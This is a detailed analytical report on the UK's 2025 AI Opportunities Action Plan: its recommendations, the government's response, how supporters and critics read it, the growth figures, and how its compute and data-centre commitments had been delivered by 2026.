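# The UK's AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025 and its case for growth

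## What the plan says and how it was launched

The AI Opportunities Action Plan is a set of 50 recommendations on how Britain should build, use and profit from artificial intelligence. Matt Clifford, a technology investor, wrote it for the Labour government, which published it on 13 January 2025 with a point-by-point response. Prime Minister Keir Starmer launched both in a speech that morning. Most of the recommendations concern things a state can supply or speed up, such as computing power, electricity connections, public data, training and contracts. Clifford's stated aim was economic growth, along with better public services.

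Clifford had worked in both business and government. He co-founded Entrepreneur First, a firm that backs people who want to start a technology company before they have one, and he chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds high-risk research. He also represented Rishi Sunak, then the Conservative prime minister, for the first AI Safety Summit, which Sunak hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. There, governments and AI companies discussed the dangers of the most capable models. Sunak's government also founded the AI Safety Institute (AISI), which tests such models and was renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

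Labour won the general election in July 2024 and within days commissioned Clifford to write the plan, through the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Peter Kyle, the department's secretary of state, wrote the foreword and presented the plan to Parliament. The government labels the plan an independent report. The recommendations are Clifford's own, and they became policy only so far as ministers agreed to them.

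### The fifty recommendations

The UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025) makes 50 recommendations in three parts. Thirty are about foundations, 19 are about getting people and organisations to use AI, and the last is about winning Britain a share in frontier companies, which build the most capable general-purpose models.

Recommendations 1 to 6 deal with compute, the computing power needed to train and run AI systems. Clifford wanted Britain to use three kinds: sovereign compute, which the public sector owns or allocates; private data centres in the country; and machines abroad that British researchers could use under agreements with allies. He expected sovereign compute to be the smallest of the three. He asked for a long-term infrastructure plan within six months, backed by a ten-year investment commitment. He also wanted the AI Research Resource (AIRR), the publicly funded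 supercomputers open to British researchers and smaller firms, to grow at least twentyfold by 2030. For private data centres he proposed AI Growth Zones, areas where the government would speed up planning permission and access to electricity.

In his speech, Starmer compared the twentyfold expansion of public computing capacity to trading his father's old Ford Cortina for a Formula One McLaren. Clifford assumed in his footnotes that by 2030 a pound spent on AI chips would buy eight times as much computation, so the chips for the expansion would cost about two and a half times what the existing capacity cost. He also assumed that the need for compute would keep growing fourfold a year, which compounds to roughly a thousandfold over five years. Clifford wrote that Britain must "run to stand still", but on his own assumptions a public resource that grew only twentyfold would fall behind that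 need.

Recommendations 7 to 13 concern data, and most are instructions for the National Data Library, a government programme for making public-sector data available to researchers and AI developers. Clifford wanted officials to pick at least five valuable public datasets quickly. He also wanted them to collect new data, for instance by inviting researchers and companies to propose datasets worth creating, and to offer data and compute together as a reason to set up in Britain. Recommendation 13 proposes a copyright-cleared collection of British cultural material that the country could license to AI developers worldwide. Possible partners include the BBC, the British Library and the Natural History Museum.

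Recommendations 14 to 22, on talent, have two quite different aims. One is for universities, colleges and employers to train tens of thousands more AI professionals by 2030. Clifford based this target on internal DSIT estimates, before the shortage had been measured. The last official survey of the AI labour market dated from 2020, so in recommendation 14 he asked the government to find out how big the shortage was.

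His other aim was to attract a very small number of exceptional people. He proposed a scholarship as prestigious as the Rhodes or the Fulbright, starting with 100 students from Britain and abroad, and a headhunting team inside government that could make personal offers to leading researchers. He also pointed out that Britain's High Potential Individual visa, meant for graduates of top foreign universities, left the Indian Institutes of Technology and Carnegie Mellon University off its list of eligible institutions, although they train some of the world's best AI engineers. In Recommendation 21, he asks the government to find a way for such graduates to come to Britain.

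Recommendations 23 to 30 cover regulation and safety. Clifford wanted the government to keep funding and expanding AISI, and to change copyright law so that British rules on text and data mining, the copying of works for computers to analyse, would be at least as competitive as the EU's. In several recommendations he asked sector regulators to promote AI as well as police it. In recommendation 28 he wanted ministers to require every regulator to report publicly each year on how it had enabled AI-driven growth. If that failed, he suggested what is probably the plan's most radical idea, a central body that could license trials of AI products despite a sector's rules and take on the liability if something went wrong.

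Recommendations 31 to 42 cover the public sector's own use of AI, under the slogan "Scan, Pilot, Scale". Scanning means knowing what AI can do and where it might help, with a named AI lead for each of the government's five headline goals, or "missions". Piloting means building or buying small trials fast and publishing the results. Scaling means taking the few that work and paying centrally to spread them beyond the hospital trust or council that first tried them. Clifford's model for scaling was an NHS fund that had given £21 million to twelve imaging networks, covering 66 hospital trusts, to buy AI diagnostic tools.

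The proposals on buying and hiring give the slogan some content. In recommendation 38, Clifford proposed staged procurement, in which a department could quickly spend a small sum to try a product and add controls only as the sums grew. It would also pay start-ups for each round of a competition they got through, even if they lost in the end. In recommendation 36, he wanted the civil service to benchmark pay for AI specialists to at least 75% of the private-sector rate.

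Recommendations 43 to 46 extend this to the government's effect on the market. Clifford saw the state as the AI industry's largest customer and wanted its purchasing to reflect that. One proposal was a "contemplation" clause, which would require contractors to keep checking for newer technology and adopt it, rather than supply for years whatever was current at signing. Recommendations 47 to 49, on private firms, are less substantial. They propose including AI in the government's Industrial Strategy, appointing "sector champions" in industries such as finance and life sciences, and helping smaller businesses outside the richest regions.

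In Recommendation 50, Clifford proposed a new unit, UK Sovereign AI, that would invest in AI companies, form joint ventures with them, and offer them data, computing sites and help recruiting from abroad. In return, Britain would get a financial stake and some influence over how frontier AI is governed. He acknowledged that this went far beyond leaving things to the market, and cited Japan's trade ministry and Singapore's Economic Development Board in the 1960s as precedents.

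### How much of it the government accepted

The launch press release, the UK government's *Prime Minister sets out blueprint to turbocharge AI* (2025), says that Starmer agreed to take forward all 50 recommendations. Starmer (2025) also committed to "all the recommendations" in *PM speech on AI Opportunities Action Plan*. The UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan: government response* (2025) contains a table with a reply and a delivery date for each recommendation.

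In that table, the government agreed to 47 recommendations and "partially" agreed to two, numbers 13 and 21. On recommendation 13, for a British media dataset, it promised only to talk to partner organisations about what role government might have. On recommendation 21, it replied that graduates of universities missing from the visa list could use one of several other visas, but did not address Clifford's complaint that those routes were costly and complicated. The table records neither full nor partial agreement to recommendation 24, on copyright. It states only that the government had launched a consultation, and gives a delivery date of the end of 2024, which had already passed when the table was published.

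The copyright case mattered most because the consultation was still open, and would run until 25 February 2025. The law firm Mishcon de Reya noted in *UK Government launches AI Opportunities Action Plan* that some rights holders already doubted whether ministers would heed the replies, having read that the prime minister accepted all 50 recommendations. Their worry was reasonable, because ministers could not have accepted Clifford's recommendation on copyright and still have an open mind about it.

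Forty-seven out of 50 is still a very high rate of acceptance for an outside review. But "agree" covers a wide range of commitments. Recommendations 7 to 12, on data, all received the same reply, that DSIT would explore how to take them forward. In at least a dozen of the 47 cases the main promise was to explore, consider or scope something. In other cases the UK government agreed to a weaker version of what Clifford had written:

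- He asked for a ten-year investment commitment on compute (recommendation 1) and got a ten-year "roadmap".
- He wanted ministers to require annual reports from all regulators (28). They undertook to request them from regulators with significant AI activities, and did not mention the central licensing body.
- He set a floor for specialists' pay (36). The reply was that DSIT would build on existing work to hire AI talent, with no figure.

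Other replies were quite specific. The government named Culham in Oxfordshire, the headquarters of the UK Atomic Energy Authority, as the first AI Growth Zone, with a data centre that would start at 100 megawatts and might grow to 500. It also promised to start work on a new supercomputer that would at least double the capacity of the AIRR. Ministers had the most to announce on infrastructure, and it dominated the launch.

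### The launch at University College London

The government sent out its publicity on the evening before Starmer's speech at University College London on Monday morning. In a statement late on Sunday, he promised that AI would "drive incredible change" for teachers, small businesses and planning offices (Fortune, 2025).

Starmer began with the story of Deb Kelly, a prison officer who had collapsed with a stroke two years earlier. Her doctors used AI to find the exact position of the blood clot, the procedure took less than three minutes, and she survived. He used her story to argue that AI was already changing ordinary lives, then gave more everyday examples, such as spotting potholes and predicting which patients would miss an appointment. He then turned to investors and founders, told them that Britain would be "one of the great AI superpowers", and offered them faster planning decisions,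 grid connections and access to data.

Starmer also announced that Clifford was joining his Downing Street team as adviser to the prime minister on AI opportunities. Clifford, who wrote the plan, would now help carry it out with a team drawn from No 10 and DSIT. Demis Hassabis, the Nobel laureate who co-founded Google DeepMind, would also lend the government his expertise, in a looser role for which the announcement gave no title.

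On launch day, the UK government said three companies had committed £14 billion of private investment and would create 13,250 jobs. Most of the money came from Vantage Data Centers, which planned to spend over £12 billion on British data centres and expected to create more than 11,500 jobs. Nscale, a British AI infrastructure company, accounted for the remaining £2 billion or so. Kyndryl, an IT services firm, planned up to 1,000 jobs in Liverpool, with no stated investment. These were the companies' plans for the next several years, not completed investments.

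*Nice, shiny speech about AI, prime minister… shame about the dodgy wifi*, Murphy's sketch for the Independent, describes a launch audience that waited an hour in a room where the wifi did not work. Government borrowing costs were rising that day, and reporters asked about the public finances and whether Rachel Reeves would remain chancellor. A plan for growth was clearly useful to a government facing those questions.

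The best-remembered line of the launch is that Britain would "mainline" AI into its veins. There is no good evidence that Starmer said it, though many people believe he did. The claim that the plan "mainlines AI into the veins of this enterprising nation" appears in the press release, outside the passage that quotes the prime minister, and is not in the published transcript of his speech. Murphy, who was in the room, attributed the line to a handout from No 10, and Global Government Forum's *UK prime minister reveals plan for AI to ‘turbocharge every single element’* attributed it to the government's announcement.

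Other outlets attributed the phrase more directly to Starmer. Wilde (2025), in *‘It riles me’, admits ex-Labour adviser as he slams ‘terrifying’ AI remarks*, reported for GB News that the prime minister had pledged to "mainline AI into the veins of the nation". An editorial in The Independent called the language of his keynote speech alarming and quoted the veins line in the next sentence, so a reader would naturally assume it came from the speech. The mistake is small, since Starmer is answerable for words his government published, but the transcript is a better guide to his own views on AI.

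### Who has been in charge since

Few of the people who launched the plan are still responsible for it. Clifford left his advisory post in July 2025, after about six months. Jade Leung, AISI's chief technology officer, succeeded him as the prime minister's AI adviser and kept her job at the institute.

A much larger change came in July 2026, when Andy Burnham replaced Starmer as prime minister and broke up DSIT, the department that had commissioned the plan and was carrying it out. According to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, a fact sheet of 22 July 2026, AI strategy, public-sector AI adoption and AISI moved to the Cabinet Office. Science and innovation went to the enlarged business department, and the Government Digital Service, telecoms and online safety went to the culture department. Times Higher Education's *Lucy Powell named education secretary as science department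 axed* (2026) reported that Downing Street was merging DSIT with the business department, under Jonathan Reynolds, but that department took only science and innovation.

The fact sheet does not name AI Growth Zones, the AIRR, the National Data Library or UK Sovereign AI, the plan's best-known projects. The Institute for Government, a think tank that studies how Whitehall works, called the break-up a mistake. It argued that three departments with wider briefs would find it harder to coordinate than one department had, and that confusion would follow unless Burnham made clear who was responsible for what. That seems a particular risk for this plan, because Clifford wanted data, compute and investment offered to companies as a single package.

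To address the coordination problem, Burnham set up an AI Taskforce in the new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. The UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government*, from 24 July 2026, names Lord Vallance as its chair. Vallance was the government's chief scientific adviser during the pandemic and had been science minister until that month. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, leads the Taskforce and attends Cabinet. Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026) reported that the official Ollie Ilott took over its day-to-day running in August.

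Leung gave up her full-time posts at the end of September for personal reasons. The Cabinet Office said in *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) that she would stay on as vice-chair of AISI and security adviser to the Taskforce, and that a new adviser to the prime minister would follow "in due course". Burnham was still looking for one in late October, according to a Guardian report cited in EconoTimes' *Burnham Seeks AI and Economic Advisers for Downing Street* (2026). On 30 November, he announced a Cabinet committee on AI and said that he would chair it (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026).

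## How supporters and critics read the plan

Clifford and the ministers who launched his plan believed Britain had more to lose from holding back on AI than from spending too much on it. Some critics thought he and the ministers had played down the risks, and others wanted to know who would benefit. Another group, mostly in universities and trade bodies, liked the aim but doubted the government could achieve it.

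### Clifford's argument

In the plan, Clifford judged that experts on balance expect rapid progress in AI to continue. He called investing heavily an "asymmetric bet" because Britain would still end up with useful tools, infrastructure and trained people if progress slowed. If it held back and progress continued, he argued, the future of science, technology and work would be settled "entirely outside our borders".

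He also argued that Britain must be "an AI maker, not just an AI taker", owning part of the industry as well as using its products, because whoever decides how AI systems operate and what values they reflect will have great influence over everyone else. He thought the leading companies were too far ahead for private investors to back a new challenger on their own, at least for the next two or three years. The state would therefore have to help create national champions, as Japan's trade ministry, MITI, once did.

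The forecast has held up. AI has kept advancing quickly, and British firms are using more of it. The share of businesses using at least one type of AI doubled in two years, to 30% in September 2026, according to official survey figures in the OBR's *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2026). (The OBR, or Office for Budget Responsibility, makes the official forecasts for the economy and public finances.)

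The bet on investing early is less solid. Clifford did not estimate the cost of investing too soon or too late. He expected computation to become much cheaper by 2030, so investing too soon has a real cost, because chips bought early lose most of their value within a few years. His reassurance that Britain would still benefit from today's AI if progress slowed also covers only part of the plan. Britain could get that benefit by using American models, and a state-backed company trying to catch up at the frontier might produce no return on the money.

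The best evidence for building domestic AI capacity came eighteen months after the plan, from economists at the International Monetary Fund (IMF). In *Unlocking AI-Led Productivity Growth in the United Kingdom*, Bellon, Deb and colleagues (2026) treated that capacity as a kind of insurance. They modelled what would happen if export restrictions or market power made foreign AI 25% more expensive for British firms to adopt. After five years, annual output would be about £82 billion lower than otherwise. If firms could switch to a British alternative that delivered 90% of the benefits, the country would recover roughly half of that loss.

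That looks like very cheap insurance when set against the government's commitment of just over £2 billion. But the model assumes that the British alternative exists, and reaching 90% of the frontier level would be hard. Bellon and colleagues themselves note that the Chinese developer DeepSeek scores about 74% of that level on one broad index. They also call the danger speculative, because British firms can currently buy foreign models on competitive terms.

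They do agree with Clifford that the market will underinvest. No single firm has a reason to pay for a backup that loses money today, even if every firm would want one in a crisis. However, they advise Britain to build the conditions for its AI industry to grow quickly, such as energy, computing power and good data, rather than try to replicate frontier models. This advice supports the plan's first 30 recommendations much better than its last. Clifford covered his precedents from Japan and Singapore in a single sentence, and did not look at what those governments had spent or how often they had backed the wrong companies.

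Making AI in Britain also does not guarantee British control over it. Clifford counted DeepMind among Britain's "local AI winners", but Google owns it. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), a set of comments collected for journalists, Shweta Singh of the University of Warwick cited that ownership as a weakness. Clifford also described AISI as a growing source of international influence for Britain. It gets that influence by testing models, most of them built by foreign companies, so a country that mainly buys AI can evidently have some say over its safety.

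### What the growth figures mean

The best-known number from the launch is the UK government's estimate that AI could be worth up to "an average £47 billion" each year over a decade. The government's press release based this on an IMF estimate that AI could raise productivity by as much as 1.5 percentage points a year. The figure could mean that AI would make the economy £47 billion bigger than it would otherwise be, or that it would add a further £47 billion every year, which would make the gain about ten times as large by the end of the decade.

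Official figures show that the second reading is right and the £47 billion is one year's addition, with the next year's coming on top of it. The OBR puts government debt interest in 2025-26 at £109 billion, or 3.5% of GDP, which makes GDP about £3.1 trillion, and 1.5% of that is £47 billion. Ten years of extra growth at 1.5% compound to 16%, which was also the IMF's upper estimate of the total gain, as reported in Bloomberg's *IMF Expects UK Economy to Be Big Growth Winner From AI Boom* (2024). Based on today's GDP, the economy would be about £500 billion a year larger after ten years. The government's claim was far bigger than most readers would have noticed, and it used the top of the IMF's range of 0.9% to 1.5% a year.

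The plan's own headline figure is harder to defend. Clifford wrote that AI adoption could grow the economy by £400 billion by 2030, which is about 13% of GDP. Even five years of £47 billion additions would total only £235 billion. His source was *Google's Impact in the UK 2023*, a report by the consultancy Public First. *Unlocking the UK's AI Potential*, the firm's report for Microsoft, estimated that AI and cloud computing together could add over £550 billion by 2035. Google and Microsoft both sell AI. The estimates may still be right, but a consultancy's report on Google's impact is a weak basis for a national growth forecast.

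The evidence for time savings is even weaker. Clifford wrote that AI assistants save employees up to 20% of their time, and that AI drafting cuts the time it takes to produce professional documents by 20 to 80%. The UK government text cites the same source for both claims, "Business leader interviews, August 2024", but doesn't identify the leaders or explain how the savings were measured.

Most other estimates are lower than the one in the press release. The UK government's *AI Skills Boost* explainer cites a range from the OECD. BCG's *The UK's £1 Trillion AI Opportunity* modelled three scenarios. The OBR gave its own upper estimate in November 2025, as reported in Bloomberg's *AI May Help Britain's Economy, But Not Soon Enough for Labour* (2025).

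| Estimate | Measure | Gain from AI |
|---|---|---|
| IMF in 2024, reported by Bloomberg | Productivity growth | 0.9 to 1.5 points a year |
| OECD, cited by the UK government | Labour productivity growth | 0.4 to 1.3 points a year |
| BCG | Labour productivity growth | 0.3 to 0.8 points a year |
| OBR in 2025, reported by Bloomberg | Productivity growth | Up to 0.8 points within ten years |
| IMF research cited by Bellon and colleagues | Total factor productivity | 0.1 to 0.5% a year |

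The last row uses a narrower measure, total factor productivity, which is the part of output that extra labour and capital do not explain. In their central scenario, Bellon and colleagues expect AI to raise it by 1.4% over a decade. They expect output to rise more, by about 8%, because firms would also invest more. The 8% is therefore the fairest figure to compare with the earlier 16%, so IMF economists now expect about half of the gain promised in the press release. Even that estimate depends on Britain fixing its problems with planning, energy costs and finance for growing companies. It also includes spending on foreign AI services, which adds less to British incomes.

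Some supporters attached caveats to the 1.5-point figure. The Tony Blair Institute's *The Economic Case for Reimagining the State* used it but warned that the timing was highly uncertain. The Treasury also kept using the figure, and in July 2025 the minister Lord Livermore repeated it in a written answer, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Business* (2025), with the condition that Britain embrace AI "fully and safely".

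British data do not yet show a clear AI boom. The OBR expects trend productivity growth from all causes of 0.7% in 2027 and 1.1% in 2031, which is less than the government hoped for from AI alone in its press release. Since late 2024, output per worker has grown at an annual rate of 7.6% in information and communication, faster than before the pandemic. But growth has also picked up in hotels and restaurants, where AI probably matters much less, and it has slowed sharply in finance, where one would expect AI to help. AI may well raise British growth a good deal in the 2030s, but the government should not have led with the top of the most optimistic range.

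### Safety and public trust

Ministers left themselves open to the charge that they had dropped safety for growth. In its press release, the government called the plan "a marked move from the previous government's approach" and complained that "blockers" had controlled the public discourse for too long. The plan itself is milder in tone. In his foreword, Peter Kyle said Britain should lead on AI's opportunities as it had on AI safety, and Clifford listed AISI among the strengths without which his ambitions would not be credible. Whether the plan looked like a break with Bletchley or the next step after it depended largely on whether one read the press release or the plan.

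Tom Skinner, a special adviser at DSIT under Sunak in 2023 and 2024, saw the plan as a break from earlier policy. In *Government needs a moral vision for AI in society*, written the day after the launch, he accepted that a focus on growth was necessary but complained that the plan offered nothing to prevent the misuse of AI in surveillance and disinformation. He thought this omission would also hurt adoption. In a YouGov survey published that week, almost a third of Britons expected AI to make public services worse, and over 20% expected it to make no difference.

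Skinner is right about the omission. None of the 50 recommendations deals specifically with surveillance or disinformation, and Clifford cites police use of automated threat detection as an example of AI already doing good. But he did address risk. He backed AISI, asked the government to clarify quickly how it would regulate frontier models, and called for significant investment in tools for checking whether AI systems work as intended. In the Science Media Centre collection, Adam Leon Smith of BCS, the professional body for computing, praised the plan for recognising that safety and oversight could set Britain apart.

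Gaia Marcus, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of data and AI on society, liked much of the plan, including its ideas on government purchasing and better-funded regulators. But in her statement to the Science Media Centre, she objected to making regulators pursue growth, because their main job is to protect the public and they lose authority if people stop believing that they do it. She also asked the government to look beyond "a narrow subset of extreme risks" and explain how it would address the broader harms of AI. More money for AISI would therefore not be enough for her, because its best-known work is on the most extreme dangers.

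Clifford replied to such critics that good regulation helps growth, because clear rules give businesses the confidence to invest. The government had also softened the proposal that most worried Marcus by asking regulators for growth reports rather than requiring them.

Later economic evidence on the link between rules and growth supports both Clifford and Marcus. Bellon and colleagues estimate that halving the constraint from regulatory uncertainty would add 1.7 percentage points to output after ten years. They would do this by clarifying what the rules allow. They would keep the other half of the constraint, which they attribute to real safety and accountability requirements, such as a doctor's responsibility for clinical decisions. The estimate is rough because it relies on a global survey in which just over one in five executives said that compliance was greatly limiting their use of AI.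 Still, it gives ministers little reason to treat people who ask for rules as blockers.

### Who gains

On launch day, the Institute for the Future of Work, a research body, welcomed the government's ambition but insisted that growth and productivity "are not ends in themselves" (IFOW, 2025). It wanted ministers to plan for AI's effects on jobs and places from the start. Singh made a related point about geography, since technology companies have tended to cluster in London and the South East.

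Clifford did address this by proposing to direct AI Growth Zones to post-industrial towns and to have the state's lifelong training programmes prepare workers for jobs that AI would change. But when the government promised "more money in the pockets of working people", it left out that the IMF forecast behind the £47 billion also predicted worse income inequality, as Bloomberg reported at the time. Bellon and colleagues now predict much the same, with higher wages overall, lower wages for many displaced workers, and a growing gap in wealth as returns to capital rise. They recommend redistribution alongside the measures for growth, but the plan makes no recommendation on redistribution.

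Technology companies welcomed the plan. The UK government's press release includes praise from senior figures at Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Cohere, Amazon Web Services and the employers' group CBI. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called it a "bold approach" and said the UK government could be among the first to transform its services with AI. These companies know the technology well, and some had already invested in Britain. But they were also likely to sell to a government that had just promised to buy much more AI, so their approval is not strong evidence that the plan was good for everyone else.

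Critics of the industry's influence also looked at Clifford. *Matt Clifford's declared outside interests*, published by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology in February 2025, listed about 40 direct shareholdings, including in the childcare company Koru Kids and the military AI company Helsing. He was also chief executive of Entrepreneur First. His post as the prime minister's adviser was unpaid, and the minister Feryal Clark told Parliament that he had declared his interests and agreed safeguards with the department's top official, according to Parallel Parliament's *Matt Clifford* (2025).

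The safeguards were fairly strict. Clifford could not make new investments in AI, computing infrastructure or digital skills, and he had to stay out of public procurement decisions. He could not take part in Entrepreneur First's investment decisions until ten weeks after he left the post. He also agreed to try to sell his shares in Faculty, a British AI company, for no more than they were worth when he signed. The department recorded on 24 February 2025 that he had sold them all.

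These conditions came with the adviser's job, after he had written the plan. The register lists him as lead reviewer from 22 July to 3 September 2024, but the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (2024) first published it on 10 October, so the public could not consult it during the review. The department's *Response* (2024) to a freedom of information request about his Faculty shares came on the same day.

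The register was also incomplete. *Starmer's top AI advisor did not declare role at Hakluyt*, by the investigative newsletter Democracy for Sale, reported that it omitted Clifford's role at Hakluyt Capital, which ran a £40 million AI investment fund. ARIA's own register that January listed him on Hakluyt Capital's advisory committee (ARIA, 2025). DSIT told the newsletter that Clifford had declared all relevant interests to the department in full, so the omission seems to have been the department's. The newsletter later obtained a longer list, and its article *Revealed* reported that he had interests in almost 500 technology firms, presumably held largely through Entrepreneur First.

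None of this shows that Clifford shaped a recommendation to suit a company he part-owned. His holdings were so broad that he would hardly have needed to, because easier procurement and cheaper computing help start-ups in general. Recusal works for a decision about one company, but not for a national strategy. The government wanted someone who understood start-ups, and such people usually own shares in them. The government should have published his full interests before he started.

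The question arose again in September 2026, when Clifford joined Anthropic to run its relations with governments outside North America. He planned to keep chairing ARIA, which uses Anthropic's technology under a commercial licence. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, called this a "clear conflict of interest", and within days Clifford announced that he would leave ARIA, Jones (2026) reported in Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role*. ARIA replied that the business department had reviewed the arrangement and agreed safeguards, and Anthropic said that Clifford had played no part in its dealings with the agency. According to The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job*, nobody has alleged that he did anything improper.

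Tom Brake of the campaign group Unlock Democracy argued more broadly that people who take detailed knowledge of AI policy into a private company can weaken the state's position when it later argues for caution. Clifford explained his move in The Stack's *UK's ARIA chair and former AI tsar joins Anthropic*, saying that no single actor should make the decisions that shape AI's impact and that Anthropic takes this seriously.

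The move also bears on Britain's chances of becoming an AI maker. The Next Web reports that in August 2026 Anthropic signed a $45 billion computing deal with Nscale, the British infrastructure company that had promised investment at the plan's launch. The deal is worth about £33 billion, some 67 times the £500 million behind UK Sovereign AI.

### Doubts about delivery

Many supporters of Clifford's aims mainly wanted to know how the government would carry them out. In the UK government's press release, Julian David, chief executive of the trade body techUK, called the measures well thought out but said investors would want more detail within six months. John Lazar, president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, welcomed the new public computing power and the National Data Library, and asked the government to make sure smaller British AI firms could use them.

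Anthony Cohn, a computer scientist at the University of Leeds and the Alan Turing Institute, made the most specific criticisms. He told the Science Media Centre that it would be "extraordinarily hard" to train tens of thousands of AI professionals by 2030, and that a scholarship for 100 students was "a drop in the ocean". A PhD takes about four years, so universities would have had to recruit the new students almost at once. Visa fees and the NHS surcharge were putting off researchers from abroad, and master's courses had lost many students after changes to the visa rules. He also warned against treating AI as a "magic panacea", especially in the short term.

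The government has since put money into skills, including £200 million for AI courses and £17.6 million for the scholarships. But Cohn's criticism still holds. Bellon and colleagues find that Britain is paying for short introductory courses and a small number of exceptional researchers. The worst shortages are between those levels, among the engineers and data scientists whom firms need to put AI to work. The government has also stopped funding master's-level apprenticeships for people aged 22 and over, and the inflow of workers with AI skills from abroad has fallen sharply. To halve the extra pay that AI skills command, Britain would need about 27% more AI specialists after five years and 43% more after ten.

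Supporters and critics of the plan disagree partly over values, such as how much inequality people should accept in return for growth. They also disagree on two factual questions, whether the data centres, computing power and public data that the government promised have arrived, and whether safety became a lower priority once growth became the main reason for having an AI policy.

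## Have the data centres, computing power and data arrived?

Public computing power has come furthest of the three. Isambard-AI, a large AI supercomputer in Bristol, has been running since July 2025. The AI Growth Zones have attracted some finance and customers, but most of the promised data centres do not exist yet. The National Data Library has funding and guidelines but few datasets.

### How an AI Growth Zone works

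A large data centre needs land, planning permission and a lot of electricity. DSIT's *Delivering AI Growth Zones* (2025) called slow grid connections the biggest obstacle. Developers had filled the connection queue with speculative requests, so a serious project could wait years behind others that might never go ahead. DSIT planned to remove the speculative projects, offer the freed capacity to the zones and other strategic projects first, and reserve future capacity for them. It was also exploring ways to let developers build their own high-voltage lines and substations. It estimated that its measures could cut the wait for power by up to five years.

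Scottish wind farms sometimes generate more power than the grid can carry to where people need it, which costs money. A data centre close to the turbines can reduce that cost by using some of the power on the spot. From April 2027, DSIT intends to pass the saving on to data centres in the zones through an electricity discount of up to £24 per megawatt-hour in Scotland, £16 in Cumbria and £14 in the North East. The discount could be worth £80 million a year to a 500-megawatt data centre.

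DSIT promised national planning guidance in favour of the zones, £4.5 million for specialist planners to help councils, and more use of ministers' power to take over planning decisions. English councils will keep all the growth in business rates from a zone for 25 years, which DSIT estimated at £5 million to £10 million a year for each completed site.

Only one of the five zones, the North East, gets both the planning reforms and the electricity discount. The planning reforms apply to England, and for the three zones in Wales and Scotland, DSIT could only offer to work with the devolved governments. The discount does not cover Oxfordshire or Wales. Culham, in Oxfordshire, therefore gets the planning reforms without cheaper power, Lanarkshire gets cheaper power without the planning reforms, and the two Welsh zones get neither.

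### The record in the five zones

By January 2026 the government had designated zones at Culham, in the North East, in North and South Wales, and in Lanarkshire. In its progress report that month, it credited them with "generating £28.2 billion in investment" and creating more than 15,000 jobs. It also listed moving the zones from designation to delivery among the work still to do. Designation puts a zone in line for official help, but its data centres still need planning permission, funding and construction before they can operate.

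Culham should have been an easy site for a data centre because the closure of the Joint European Torus, a fusion experiment, had freed a large supply of electricity there. The government promised a data centre at the site, and the official notice on Find a Tender shows that a procurement followed. The developer SUB1 announced in an undated statement on its website that it had been selected for the project. But Verdict reported in April 2026 that neither Culham nor North Wales had yet secured a private investment partner.

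Culham's public supercomputer, Sunrise, may be very useful to fusion scientists, but it is a different project from the data centre Starmer's government promised. The £45 million machine was announced in March 2026 and is expected to start work from October. Culham Campus (2026) called it an important first step towards the zone. It uses 1.4 MW, against the 100 MW planned for the data centre's first phase. In September, the UK Atomic Energy Authority's *UK and US fusion supercomputers to be linked across Atlantic* (2026) announced a plan to connect it to an American fusion laboratory's system.

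The North East has far more planning permissions, but the zone did not produce them. The blogger EuropeanPowell writes in *Zoned by the Applicants* (2026) that ten large data centres in the region already had permission in March 2025, six months before the government announced the zone, and that no more were planned. The government had said the zone could attract up to £20 billion. In reply to a freedom of information request from the campaign group Spotlight on Corruption, DSIT said this figure was an estimate of the additional investment required to use the site's electricity supply. Nobody had committed to spending that money. The progress report gives no breakdown of the £28.2 billion, so readers cannot tell how much of it is also an estimate of this sort. EuropeanPowell is a committed critic of the zones and advised on Spotlight's report, but the damaging description of the £20 billion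 figure came from DSIT itself.

The job figures have a similar weakness. DSIT acknowledged to Foxglove, a campaign group that worked on the story with the Financial Times, that its estimate for the North East came from the data centres' developer and that it had reused the figure for South Wales. It told another group that it had scaled the same figure down to get 3,400 jobs for Lanarkshire. The figures for three of the five zones are therefore based on one developer's estimate. A minister said that 1,200 of the 1,600 direct jobs in the North East would be in construction, which leaves about 40 permanent jobs at each of the ten data centres. Suppliers and local businesses would presumably gain some work too, but the headline figure is not a reliable estimate of how much.

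The North East's best-known project, Stargate UK, then went on hold. OpenAI, Nvidia and the British company Nscale had announced it in September 2025, with 8,000 AI chips at first and up to 31,000 later, partly at Cobalt Park near Newcastle. In April 2026, The Next Web's *OpenAI pauses Stargate UK* reported that OpenAI had paused the project, citing the price of industrial electricity and British copyright rules. The zone's electricity discount was still a year away. Computer Weekly's *OpenAI ‘pauses’ Stargate UK* suggested that wider uncertainties may have been behind the decision.

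Nscale's plans outside the zones have also been delayed. Verdict reported that the company's Essex data centre with Microsoft had moved from 2026 to the second quarter of 2027. According to Claw Times, a Guardian investigation in March 2026 found that the site for a planned Nscale supercomputer in Essex was still a scaffolding yard.

The news is better from South Wales and Lanarkshire. Data Centre Review's *AI Growth Zones yet to accelerate planning activity, FOI data suggests* reported in August 2026 that the cloud company Nebius had agreed to install AI equipment at Vantage Data Centers' Newport campus, becoming the first announced customer for capacity in the South Wales zone. Vantage also promised most of the investment announced on the plan's launch day.

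In Lanarkshire, the data-centre company DataVita raised about £300 million in August 2026 to expand one data centre, DV1, and build another, DV3. According to the National Wealth Fund's *DataVita secures £300 million for data centre rollout* (2026), the publicly owned fund guaranteed £202 million, which persuaded a group of banks to lend. CoreWeave, an American cloud company, has taken the full capacity of both data centres for 15 years. Because the project has both funding and a customer, it is the strongest evidence so far that a zone can work. But the £300 million is under 4% of the £8.2 billion in private investment that the UK government described as "committed" when it designated the zone in January. The taxpayer carries much of the risk, and an American company controls the computing power. Clifford wanted private data centres in Britain whoever owned them, so the project fits his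 plan, but it does little for sovereign compute.

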